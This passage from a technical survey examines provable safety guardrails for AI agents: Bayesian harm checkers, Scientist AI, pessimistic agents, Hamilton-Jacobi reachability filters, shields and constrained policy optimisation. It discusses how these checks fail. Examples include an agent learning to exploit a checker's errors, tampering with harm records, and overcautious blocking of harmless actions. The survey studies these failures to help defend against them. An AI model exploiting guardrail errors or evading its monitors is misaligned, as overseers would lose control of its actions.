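3. It draws one world model and one model of a human mentor at random from its posteriors, and works out how much reward the mentor would earn there. If that beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

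The third step is necessary because a pessimistic agent rarely explores on its own.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a twin that matches it until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. If w(μ_E) is the twin's prior weight, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

Suppose E is a dash in the corridor, and nobody has ever dashed there. Like the lamp hypothesis, the twin keeps its weight relative to the truth until E happens. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the twin, and the worst-case value of dashing is zero. The agent then prefers an action with a positive worst-case value, such as creeping, or asks the operator if there is none. Twins like this one gave the agent a loophole in the theorem about KL penalties, but here they protect against new events because the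 agent plans for the worst model instead of averaging over all of them.

Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. The list of models only has to include the twin, so some program within the allowed time and memory must be able to recognise E. But the guarantee against new events applies to welcome ones as much as to disasters, and it covers only first occurrences. If the operator dashes once without harm, the guarantee no longer covers dashing by the robot.

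Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. These results don't bound how long this takes, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general.

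### Two computations that grow out of hand

Computing the posterior is the first obstacle, because rescaling the weights requires a possibly infinite sum over all models. The algorithm in the paper checks models in descending order of prior weight until the unchecked ones can no longer affect the result. If the true environment gives each observation a probability of 1/2, then after 100 steps its prior weight has been multiplied by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the unchecked models must together weigh less than that. If the models are programs, this can mean running every program of up to about 100 bits, more than 10³⁰ in total, through the entire history.

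The second obstacle is the search over plans. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm has to look 459 steps ahead. Even with two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, it has to go through 8⁴⁵⁹ possible futures, or about 3 × 10⁴¹⁴.

The theorem also requires β to be extremely close to 1. Keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than a hundredth of the twin's prior weight. For a twin that takes 100 bits to write down, β must be within about 8 × 10⁻³³ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest the same remedy as for the imitator, letting the mentor act alone at first.

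The definition uses one worst model for an entire plan, but the published algorithm picks the worst model again at every step, so it can combine the dangers of several models. This can only lower a plan's value. An action that triggers E still has a value of zero, so the safety argument still holds, although the agent may ask for help more often. Neither version is tractable to compute.

### Checking one action at a time

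*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking actions for harm separately from planning them. The checker bounds the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the bound is above a limit C. It doesn't have to search over plans, though each theory still has to predict what the action would lead to.

They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overlook a danger that only this member recognises, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can never be lower than this member's. Since some theories fit the data better than others, the checker also has to decide which are credible enough to count.

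Let w(τ) be the posterior weight of theory τ and h(τ) the probability of harm under it. The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The checker finds the theory τ̃ for which w × h is largest. Once there is enough data,

h(truth) ≤ h(τ̃).

The proof takes one line. With enough data the truth has the largest weight of all, so

w(truth) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(truth) h(truth),

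and dividing by w(truth) gives the result. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a designer can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

Observations are not independent when an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. The truth may then never gain the largest weight. As in the proof about the cautious imitator, though, the probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. Two bounds follow, and each holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ:

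h(truth) ≤ max w(τ) h(τ) / (δ × prior weight of the truth), over all theories,

h(truth) ≤ max h(τ), over the theories in the top set.

The top set is the same as the imitator's, and its parameter α must be less than δ times the prior weight on the truth. The first bound can easily exceed 1, so Bengio and colleagues prefer the second.

Finding the top set is much harder than estimating a posterior average. About 400 random draws from the posterior are enough to estimate the average probability of harm to within 5 percentage points. But a theory with a weight of one in a million needs about 3 million draws for a 95% chance of appearing even once, and it may be the only theory under which the action is dangerous. The checker therefore has to search for credible theories that predict harm, and the agent has to wait while it does.

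### Three theories and one dash

Suppose the corridor robot is deciding whether to dash, and its designer allows at most a 5% chance of a fall. The robot has three theories about the floor, which it weighted equally at first and then reweighted using temperature readings.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of a fall | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| Damp | 0.08 | 10% | 0.008 |
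| Icy | 0.02 | 50% | 0.010 |

The posterior average is 2.7%, the sum of the last column, so a checker that uses it allows the dash. For 95% confidence in the cautious maximum, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With α at 0.01, all three theories are in the top set, so the maximum is 50% and the checker blocks the dash. With α at 0.1, only the dry theory remains in the set, so the checker allows the dash, but the theorem no longer applies.

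The rule for independent data also selects the icy theory and blocks the dash. But if half a percentage point of weight moved from the icy theory to the dry one, the dry theory would have the largest product and the estimate would drop from 50% to 1%. The rule is reliable only when there is enough data to give the true theory the most weight.

If the floor is icy, using the average lets the robot dash and fall half the time. If the floor is dry, the cautious robot creeps and earns 7 points when dashing would earn 9.9. The cautious robot also can't easily learn that it is being too careful, because the checker blocks the dashes that would show how slippery the floor is. If the operator dashed 23 times without skidding, the icy and damp theories would both drop out of the top set and the checker would let the robot dash.

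### Guardrails for an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The prior gives equal probability to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, which are few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

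The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which they set to the average payout they expected from the best lever. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and ends early if the machine explodes or if the checker, which they call a guardrail, rejects every lever. They ran 10,000 episodes under each guardrail for several values of C.

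| Guardrail | Quantity it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (for comparison only) | actual chance of an explosion | almost no explosions when C was small, many when C was 0.1 |
| Posterior average | average over all 1,024 theories | no explosions when C was small, frequent explosions when C was larger |
| Cautious maximum, α near 0 | worst case in a large top set | few explosions, but it rejected almost every lever, so rewards were low |
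| Cautious maximum, α near 1 | worst case in a very small top set | few rejections and frequent explosions |
| Independent-data rule | harm under the theory with the largest w × h | about as cautious as the maximum with α near 0 |

At intermediate values of α, the cautious maximum performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. But the theorem gives no useful confidence at those values. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The independent-data rule had no proof here because the data were not independent.

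Even perfect knowledge of the risks didn't prevent explosions when C, the limit on the risk per pull, was 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull.

In another test, Bengio and colleagues compared the cautious maximum with the true probability of an explosion. For large α, the maximum was at least as high as the true probability far more often than the theorem requires. But for levers with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low when α was large. The good overall result came from the safer levers, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

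### Replacing the posterior with a trained network

Bengio and colleagues propose scaling up by training a neural network to do the Bayesian calculation, a technique called amortised inference. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network then produces results quickly. One option is a generative flow network, which builds a theory piece by piece. It learns to produce each theory with probability proportional to the theory's prior weight times the probability the theory gave the data. Both numbers can be computed for a single theory, so training avoids summing over all theories. Researchers had already used these networks for small causal models.

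*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building an entire AI system, called Scientist AI, around this idea. It would serve partly as a guardrail that filters every action another AI proposes. According to the paper, more research is needed on whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the other AI hides its goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the training data. It can answer directly, or a second network called the Explainer can propose explanations, which the Predictor weighs and averages over. The training data separate established facts from claims that people have made, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

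The guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from giving it are too far above those from not answering. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. If the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that its answer would lead to harm, the system declines to answer.

This guardrail uses an approximate posterior average instead of the 2024 paper's cautious maximum, so in the corridor it would work from the 2.7% rather than the 50%. An average does tolerate sampler errors better. If the sampler's weights are within 1 percentage point of the true posterior in total variation distance, the average probability of harm is off by at most 1 point, and a designer can allow for that by lowering the limit.

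The cautious maximum has no such protection. If the sampler gives the icy theory a weight of 0.2% instead of 2% and adds the difference to the dry theory's weight, the average falls only from 2.7% to 1.8%. But the icy theory drops out of the top set, and the maximum falls from 50% to 10%. Making α ten times smaller restores the guarantee if the sampler never understates a weight by more than a factor of ten and the search finds every theory in the larger top set. Nobody knows what the largest such factor is for a trained network, and no factor is large enough for a theory that the network never produces.

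An agent under pressure to get its actions approved may also learn to find the checker's errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to correct for approximation error in general. They suggest finding cautious theories by training samplers to favour the highest-scoring candidates, but they don't bound how often such a sampler would miss such a theory.

The 2026 paper proves a different kind of result. It defines a dangerous Predictor as one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail, and bounds the probability that training produces one:

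P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define R_shell by sorting randomly initialised Predictors into bands by how well they fit the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so its usefulness depends on how small the two factors are. If R_shell is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

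The paper argues that both factors are small but does not measure them. Its reasons are that serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions and that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The argument concerns harm from hidden goals and explicitly excludes harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the exact posterior, which may itself underestimate a danger that the data don't reveal.

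### Realizability, harm and overcaution

All the harm bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory has nonzero prior weight. In an example from Bengio and colleagues where this fails, a coin is fair but the only two theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount, so the posterior swings between them forever. The 2026 paper responds that computer programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. That makes realizability more plausible, but a complete program for the real world would be so long that α would have to be tiny, as it was for the imitator. The 2024 paper expresses hope for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong.

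Harm is also hard to define. The method in the 2024 paper needs data that carry information about harm, rather than a formula from the developer, but the paper leaves constructing such data to future work. It suggests stating the safety rule in ordinary language and treating each possible reading as a separate hypothesis.

The theories "this causes harm" and "this makes the records show harm" make the same predictions as long as the records of harm are accurate, so more data from accurate records cannot separate them. With a small enough α, the top set probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the checker can block the first attempt to tamper.

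Overcaution may be the most practical objection. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action will be harmful, so the cautious maximum can block that action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much this would limit an agent. They suggest that a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could still outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence. That may be true at 99%, but their safety theorem can require a pessimism level β vastly closer to 1.

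### What existed by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* He planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then seek money to train a system as large as the leading ones, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million to the project and Germany announced €100 million, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

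By late November, LawZero had not published a trained Scientist AI. Its research page listed an overview of the design, a position paper, and an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims but does not give a finished algorithm. The *LawZero* page of MATS, a research mentoring programme, lists student projects on that separation and on estimating uncertainty.

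The Predictor's direct answer to a question should match the answer it gets by averaging over possible explanations. In an outside experiment, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models already have this property, though none were trained for it. The models had to infer something from records, such as whether a news source is careful, and use it to judge how likely a claim was to be true.

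GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between the two answers, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, errors tended to be larger when the gap was larger, so a guardrail could use the gap as a warning sign even when the right answer is unknown.

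However, a small gap between two answers doesn't make them accurate. On the log-odds scale that Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by 0.08 on average, but its direct answers differed from the correct ones by 0.34. The test also used only questions whose correct answers lie between 10% and 90%, whereas a guardrail against catastrophes would have to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a million.

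## Computing the set of safe states, exactly and with neural networks

The checkers in the previous section had to allow for many theories of how the world works. For a vehicle or a robot, engineers often know the equations of motion already, so they can compute in advance which states are safe. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability does this by treating safety as a game between a controller and the worst disturbance it might face. A safety filter then lets a learning agent take any action inside the safe set and overrides it only at the boundary.

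Computing the set of safe states exactly is practical only for systems with a handful of state variables. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate the set. This approximation can lose the safety guarantee even when it looks almost perfect, although testing can recover a weaker guarantee.

### Two vehicles on a collision course

The standard test problem is Air3D, in which one vehicle pursues another. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses a version in which both vehicles travel at 0.75 metres per second and can turn at up to 3 radians per second. The evader has to stay more than 25 cm from the pursuer for one second.

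Only the relative position of the vehicles matters, so three numbers describe the state. From the evader's point of view, the pursuer is a distance x₁ ahead and x₂ to the side, and its heading differs by an angle x₃. These change at the rates

x₁′ = −v + v cos x₃ + ωₑx₂,

x₂′ = v sin x₃ − ωₑx₁,

x₃′ = ωₚ − ωₑ,

where v is the speed of both vehicles, the evader chooses its turning rate ωₑ, and the pursuer chooses ωₚ. If the vehicles face each other and neither turns, cos x₃ is −1 and the gap closes at 2v, or 1.5 metres per second.

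Let l(x) be the distance between the vehicles in state x, minus 25 cm. The value function V(x, τ) is the lowest value l reaches during the next τ seconds if the evader steers to keep it high and the pursuer steers to bring it down. If V is zero or less, the pursuer can force a collision. The set of all such states is the backward reachable tube, and every state outside it is safe. Vehicles more than 1.75 metres apart are safe for one second, because they can't close more than 1.5 metres in that time. At shorter distances, whether they are safe depends on the angles.

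The computation works backwards from τ = 0, where V equals l. For a slightly longer time,

V(x, τ + h) ≈ min{ l(x), max min V(x + hx′, τ) },

where the maximum is over the evader's turns and the minimum over the pursuer's. The value is either the present gap or the best gap the evader can secure a moment later, whichever is smaller. As h shrinks to zero, this becomes the differential equation

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − l } = 0, with H = max min ∇V · x′,

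where ∇V is the list of slopes of V along the three coordinates.

The solution defines a filter that lets the learner steer freely while V is positive and applies the turn that achieves the maximum in H when V reaches zero. If V is exact, the filter keeps the evader safe from every pursuer that obeys the same limits on speed and turning. The guarantee lasts only for the chosen horizon, unless V stops changing as the horizon gets longer.

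### The cost of a grid

The usual solver stores V at the points of a grid and repeats the backward step at each point. With 100 points per axis, every added coordinate multiplies the memory by 100. The grid for Air3D takes about 4 megabytes at four bytes per value. If the state instead records each vehicle's own position and heading, the grid has six coordinates and takes 4 terabytes. A third vehicle raises that to 4 million terabytes. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five coordinates.

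Even a grid that fits in memory gives only an approximation. The solver estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points, and its errors build up from step to step. According to Bansal and Tomlin, attempts to reach seven coordinates with very coarse grids quickly accumulated such errors. A finer grid reduces them but needs more memory. Air3D is a popular benchmark partly because its boundary can also be derived almost exactly by analysis, so researchers can check their solvers against it.

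A common heuristic approximation for three vehicles is to solve each pair separately and combine the unsafe sets. This can classify unsafe states as safe, because an evader's only way of escaping the pursuer may lead it into the other evader, and no calculation about pairs can detect this. Bansal and Tomlin show a starting position that the pairwise method classifies as safe but from which the pursuer can make the two evaders collide.

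### Replacing the grid with a network

DeepReach replaces the table of grid values with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. Training doesn't require precomputed values of V. Each training step draws about 65,000 random states, inserts the network's output and slopes into the differential equation, and measures how far the left-hand side is from zero, an error called the residual. Training adjusts the network so that the residual is small and the output matches l when no time is left.

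Bansal and Tomlin train the network at τ = 0, then gradually lengthen the horizon so that correct values spread from short times to long ones. They use sine activation functions because the equation depends on slopes, which networks with more common activations represent badly. On Air3D, networks with three standard activation functions had mean squared errors about ten times as large.

The sine network's mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the values are in metres, the typical error is about 1.4 cm. Its unsafe set had a volume error of 0.43% compared with a grid solution. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The same chase in six coordinates took 17 hours and was almost as accurate. A problem with three vehicles and nine coordinates took 20 hours, and one with ten coordinates, in which two cars pass each other beside a stranded vehicle, took 25 hours.

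The six-coordinate problem is the three-coordinate one written differently, so its solution is no more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin suspect that many common robotic systems have value functions with a simpler hidden structure, but they do not expect DeepReach to overcome the growth with dimension in general. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, and its learned filter also kept a physical model car from crashing.

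Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes it hard to prove anything about safety.

### Why a small residual does not make the set safe

Training reduces the average size of the residual at sampled points, but safety depends on the residual's sign and its largest value anywhere. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains both problems. A negative residual tends to push the learned value below the true one, so the filter intervenes too early. A positive residual tends to push the learned value too high, which can put unsafe states on the safe side of the boundary. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally. In *ConDR*'s tests, DeepReach's values were too high at 34% of states in Air3D and 53% in the six-coordinate version.

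If the residual is at most δ at every state and the learned value never exceeds l, the learned value is too high by at most δτ. For a one-second horizon and a δ of 0.05, the designer could restore the guarantee by making the filter intervene at a value of 0.05 instead of zero. But a low average residual does not ensure a low residual at every state. An average of 0.001 is compatible with a residual of 0.1 on 1% of states, and those states may lie along the boundary.

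Errors at the boundary of the safe set matter most, because the filter does nothing until the system reaches that boundary. On Air3D, DeepReach classified only 0.22% of unsafe states as safe. Yet when Givens and colleagues started the evader in states that a grid solver had confirmed as safe, it collided in 4.6% of runs with the DeepReach filter on. An exact filter would have prevented all of these collisions. The DeepReach filter also steers using the gradient of V, which can be wrong even where V has the right sign.

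ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, trains the network on a slightly stricter equation, whose residual should be −ε instead of zero. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this equation is never above the true value and at most ετ below it. With their usual ε of 0.02, it is at most 2 cm too low over one second. The exact solution is therefore conservative, but the trained network only approximates it, and the network's values were still too high at 4% of Air3D states.

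| Problem | Starting states | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, DeepReach | Collisions, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 3 coordinates | confirmed safe | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two vehicles, 6 coordinates | confirmed safe | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three vehicles, 9 coordinates | not checked | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 coordinates | not checked | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the first two rows, the pursuer simply turns towards the evader. In the last two, failure may have been unavoidable from some starting states, whatever the controller. ConDR did best on every problem and hardly intervened more often than DeepReach, except on the quadrotor, where it took control on 1.4% of steps compared with DeepReach's 0.6%.

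One of Givens and colleagues' failed variants shows that caution alone isn't enough. They left out a term that stops the network from classifying every state as unsafe, and the learned safe set came out empty. It therefore contained no unsafe states, but the filter was always in control and steered by a useless value function. The evader collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

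### Testing the finished network

A designer who can't prove that the learned set is safe can still test it. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this in three steps:

1. Draw N random states from the set that the network classifies as safe.
2. Simulate the network's own safety controller from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures, which removes them all from the safe set, and repeat with new states. If no run fails, stop.

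If the learned controller avoids a collision from some state, the best possible controller could too. The learned controller's failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of states in the set from which no controller could avoid a collision.

The statistics are simple for a single test with no failures. If a fraction p of the set fails, the probability that N independent samples all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. To support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, we need

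0.999ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 samples without a failure are therefore enough, however many coordinates the system has. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such samples.

Repeating the test after each failure weakens this conclusion, because each new set could pass by luck. Over four rounds at 95% confidence, the probability of accepting a bad set could be as high as 20%. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples, however, because N grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of error shrinks. Lin and Bansal set that chance at 10⁻¹⁶. Their formula then requires 75,683 samples per round for a failure rate of 0.1%, and the procedure usually finished within three or four rounds.

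The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set for three vehicles, and about five of a million new samples from the remaining set failed. The method also corrected a deliberately undertrained network for a single car avoiding an obstacle, leaving about three failures per million. But it raises the threshold for every state to account for the single worst error, so a few states with large errors can eliminate a large safe region. Dividing the states into ten groups by predicted error and correcting each group separately recovered 35% more volume in that example.

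### Allowing a few failures

In a follow-up, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, drop the requirement that every sample succeed. If k of N samples fail, the true failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β whenever

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were exactly ε. With no failures, the formula reduces to the calculation above. With one failure, a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 4,700 samples instead of 3,000.

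Two branches of statistics lead to this bound. Scenario optimisation treats each sample as a constraint on a design and counts how many constraints the designer discards. Conformal prediction ranks the samples by a score, here the closest approach to a collision, and relies on a new sample being equally likely to fall at any rank. Lin and Bansal prove that the common "split" form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation.

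In Lin and Bansal's three-vehicle example, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, so, with 90% confidence, at most about 0.021% of the set is unsafe. Tolerating failures can make the certified set much larger. By accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999%, they enlarged the set from 56% to 81% of the state space.

No test can find a large safe set if the network is poor. When a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the learned set passed at 99.99% safety. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, penalizing it more for calling failures safe than for calling safe outcomes failures, and certified 19% of the state space. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) also feeds errors back into training, by searching for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe. The resulting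 filter had no safety violations in simulated or real car racing.

### Where a sampled certificate stops

A certificate based on samples guarantees only that failures are rare, and only for states drawn in the same way as the samples. Lin and Bansal draw states at random from the whole safe set and switch the safety controller on immediately, whereas a filter switches it on only once the learner has taken the system to the boundary. Suppose that 0.1% of the set is actually unsafe, and that all of these unsafe states lie in a thin layer along the boundary, which makes up 2% of the set. The certificate is still correct, but the safety controller fails in 5% of the states where the filter might switch it on. A designer could instead draw the test states from that layer, or from runs with the filter on.

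Runs recorded during training may not help if the system later behaves differently. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* explicitly states the usual assumption that trajectories sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. A learner that keeps improving after the test breaks this assumption, since it may find rewarding routes through previously rare states.

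Tests also miss disturbances that nobody simulates. HJ reachability covers the worst possible pursuer, but Lin and Bansal's test problems have no adversary, and both of their papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work. In Givens and colleagues' tests of the DeepReach filter with six coordinates, the evader's collision rate rose from 3.4% against the simple pursuer to 9.8% against one that used a learned value function to attack.

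Finally, the simulator may be wrong about the vehicles themselves. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter's model assumed. The collision rate of each version of ConDR stayed roughly steady until the speed error was about as large as that version's margin ε, then rose. This fits another of their theorems, which shows that a residual at or below −ε everywhere allows for modelling errors of up to ε in H.

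### Shields for finite models

If a system has a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, the risk in each state can be calculated by model checking, a set of techniques for proving properties of finite systems. A filter built from the result is usually called a shield. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) constructs a shield that keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit p.

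Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first calculate the lowest achievable risk in every state. Here too, it matters whether the approximation is too high or too low. Suppose that a robot's best action leaves it where it is with probability 0.9, takes it to safety with probability 0.05 and drops it into a pit with probability 0.05. The true risk is 50%. Ordinary value iteration starts from a risk r of zero and repeatedly replaces r with 0.05 + 0.9r, so after ten rounds it gives 33%. A shield that used this figure would allow too much risk. Starting from a risk of 1 instead gives 67% after ten rounds, and a shield that used this figure would be stricter than necessary but safe. They use interval iteration, which computes both a lower and an upper bound on the risk, and build the shield from the upper bound.

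The shield then gives the agent a risk budget, initially p. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its calculated risk. In the corridor, let p be 5%. Cell 1 always leads to the pit, so it needs a budget of 100%, and a dash reaches it one time in ten. Dashing with certainty would therefore need a budget of 10%, which is too much. Tossing a coin to choose between dashing and creeping needs exactly 5%, so the shield allows the policy that earns 8 points.

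Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions from the current state and budget stays within the limit, whatever reward it optimizes. The guarantee therefore covers training as well as the final policy. They also prove that the best shielded policy approaches the best safe one as the risk estimates become exact, if some policy has a risk strictly below p. The limit applies to each episode, so failures can still add up over a long training run.

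The main assumption is that the designer knows the probabilities that affect safety, which is a strong assumption but one that most work on shields shares. The rest of the model can stay unknown. In a version of Pac-Man, for example, the coins affect the score but not the danger from the ghost, so the risk calculation ignored them, though it still had to cover more than 100,000 states.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six problems, the smallest of which has 81 states, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. They combined the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and compared the combination with constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, two popular algorithms that limit expected cost instead. The shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training on all six problems and earned nearly the maximum reward on the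 four grid worlds.

The other two algorithms learned to respect the limits but earned poor rewards on all the problems, possibly because such tight limits slow them down. When the limit was relaxed to 50%, constrained policy optimisation found the best policy on two of the problems, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. The shield also slowed the agent, most of all on two bridge-crossing tasks, where the shortest path leads through lava and the agent had to find a detour.

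### Learning behind an imperfect filter

To prove that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance, Oh and colleagues compare an agent that may choose only safe actions with one that chooses freely behind the filter. The filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces every other action with a safe one, so both agents can carry out exactly the same actions. The best achievable reward from each state is therefore the same for both. A policy within ε of the best behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays on after training.

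The convergence part of this result still holds when the filter is a trained network, because the proof requires the filter to stay fixed but not to be correct. The agent can therefore approach the best policy the filter allows. That policy earns less reward than it could if the filter is too strict, and it may exploit the filter's errors if the filter is too loose, as with the corridor robot's dash when the filter misclassifies cell 1.

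*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) updates the safety estimate while the policy is learning instead of keeping it fixed. It trains a network to predict the probability of a future violation and proves that the policy converges to a local optimum. The proof does not limit the violations that happen during training.

Success in tests doesn't prove that a learned filter is safe either. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports two case studies in which learned filters had a perfect safety record, but warns that replacing exact value functions with learned ones does not automatically preserve the guarantee.

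Oh and colleagues' experiments show how much a filter can depend on tuning. For the filter that relied directly on a learned value, they tried a range of thresholds and kept those with the highest reward and fewest violations, 0.1 in one task and 0.4 in the other. They therefore had to let the car violate its limits to choose the threshold.

The second filter, which checked by simulation that the car could still stop, depends less on the network. Each check ran up to 100 steps of the learned fallback policy. If that policy is bad, the simulated car fails to stop and the filter rejects the action, so errors in the network reduce reward rather than safety. This works if the simulator predicts the car's motion correctly. On a real road, the same action could lead to many outcomes because of wind and other drivers, and the filter would have to check the worst of them.

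## Constrained policy optimisation: from a proved update to a runnable one

Unlike safety filters, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) doesn't need a model or simulator of the system it protects. It builds the safety limit into the learning rule, so that each updated policy should keep the expected cost of a CMDP under its limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning with guarantees at each update, even for neural network policies.

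The strongest of these guarantees applies to an update whose steps would be too small to be useful. The program Achiam and colleagues ran differs from that update in eight ways, some of which damage the guarantee much more than others.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

An agent that is about to switch from policy π to policy π′ has data only from π. CPO predicts the cost of π′ using the cost advantage A(s, a). This is how much the expected total cost would rise if the agent took action a in state s and then went back to following π. An exact formula connects the two policies:

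J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

J_C is a policy's expected discounted cost, and the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it chooses there. Those states are unknown until π′ has run, so CPO averages over the states that π visits instead.

Suppose a robot takes a cliff path on 10% of its trips and runs on 10% of those, and each run costs 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per trip. A new policy doubles both probabilities. CPO starts from the current cost of 0.01, adds 0.01 for the extra cliff trips at the old rate of running, and adds another 0.01 for the extra running on the old number of cliff trips, so it predicts a cost of 0.03. The true cost is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the prediction leaves out the extra running on the extra trips. If the limit were 0.03, the robot would adopt the new policy even though its true cost is over the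 limit.

Achiam and colleagues bound this error:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + 2γε E[D(s)]/(1 − γ)².

Both averages now run over the states that π visits. D(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the advantage averaged over the actions of π′.

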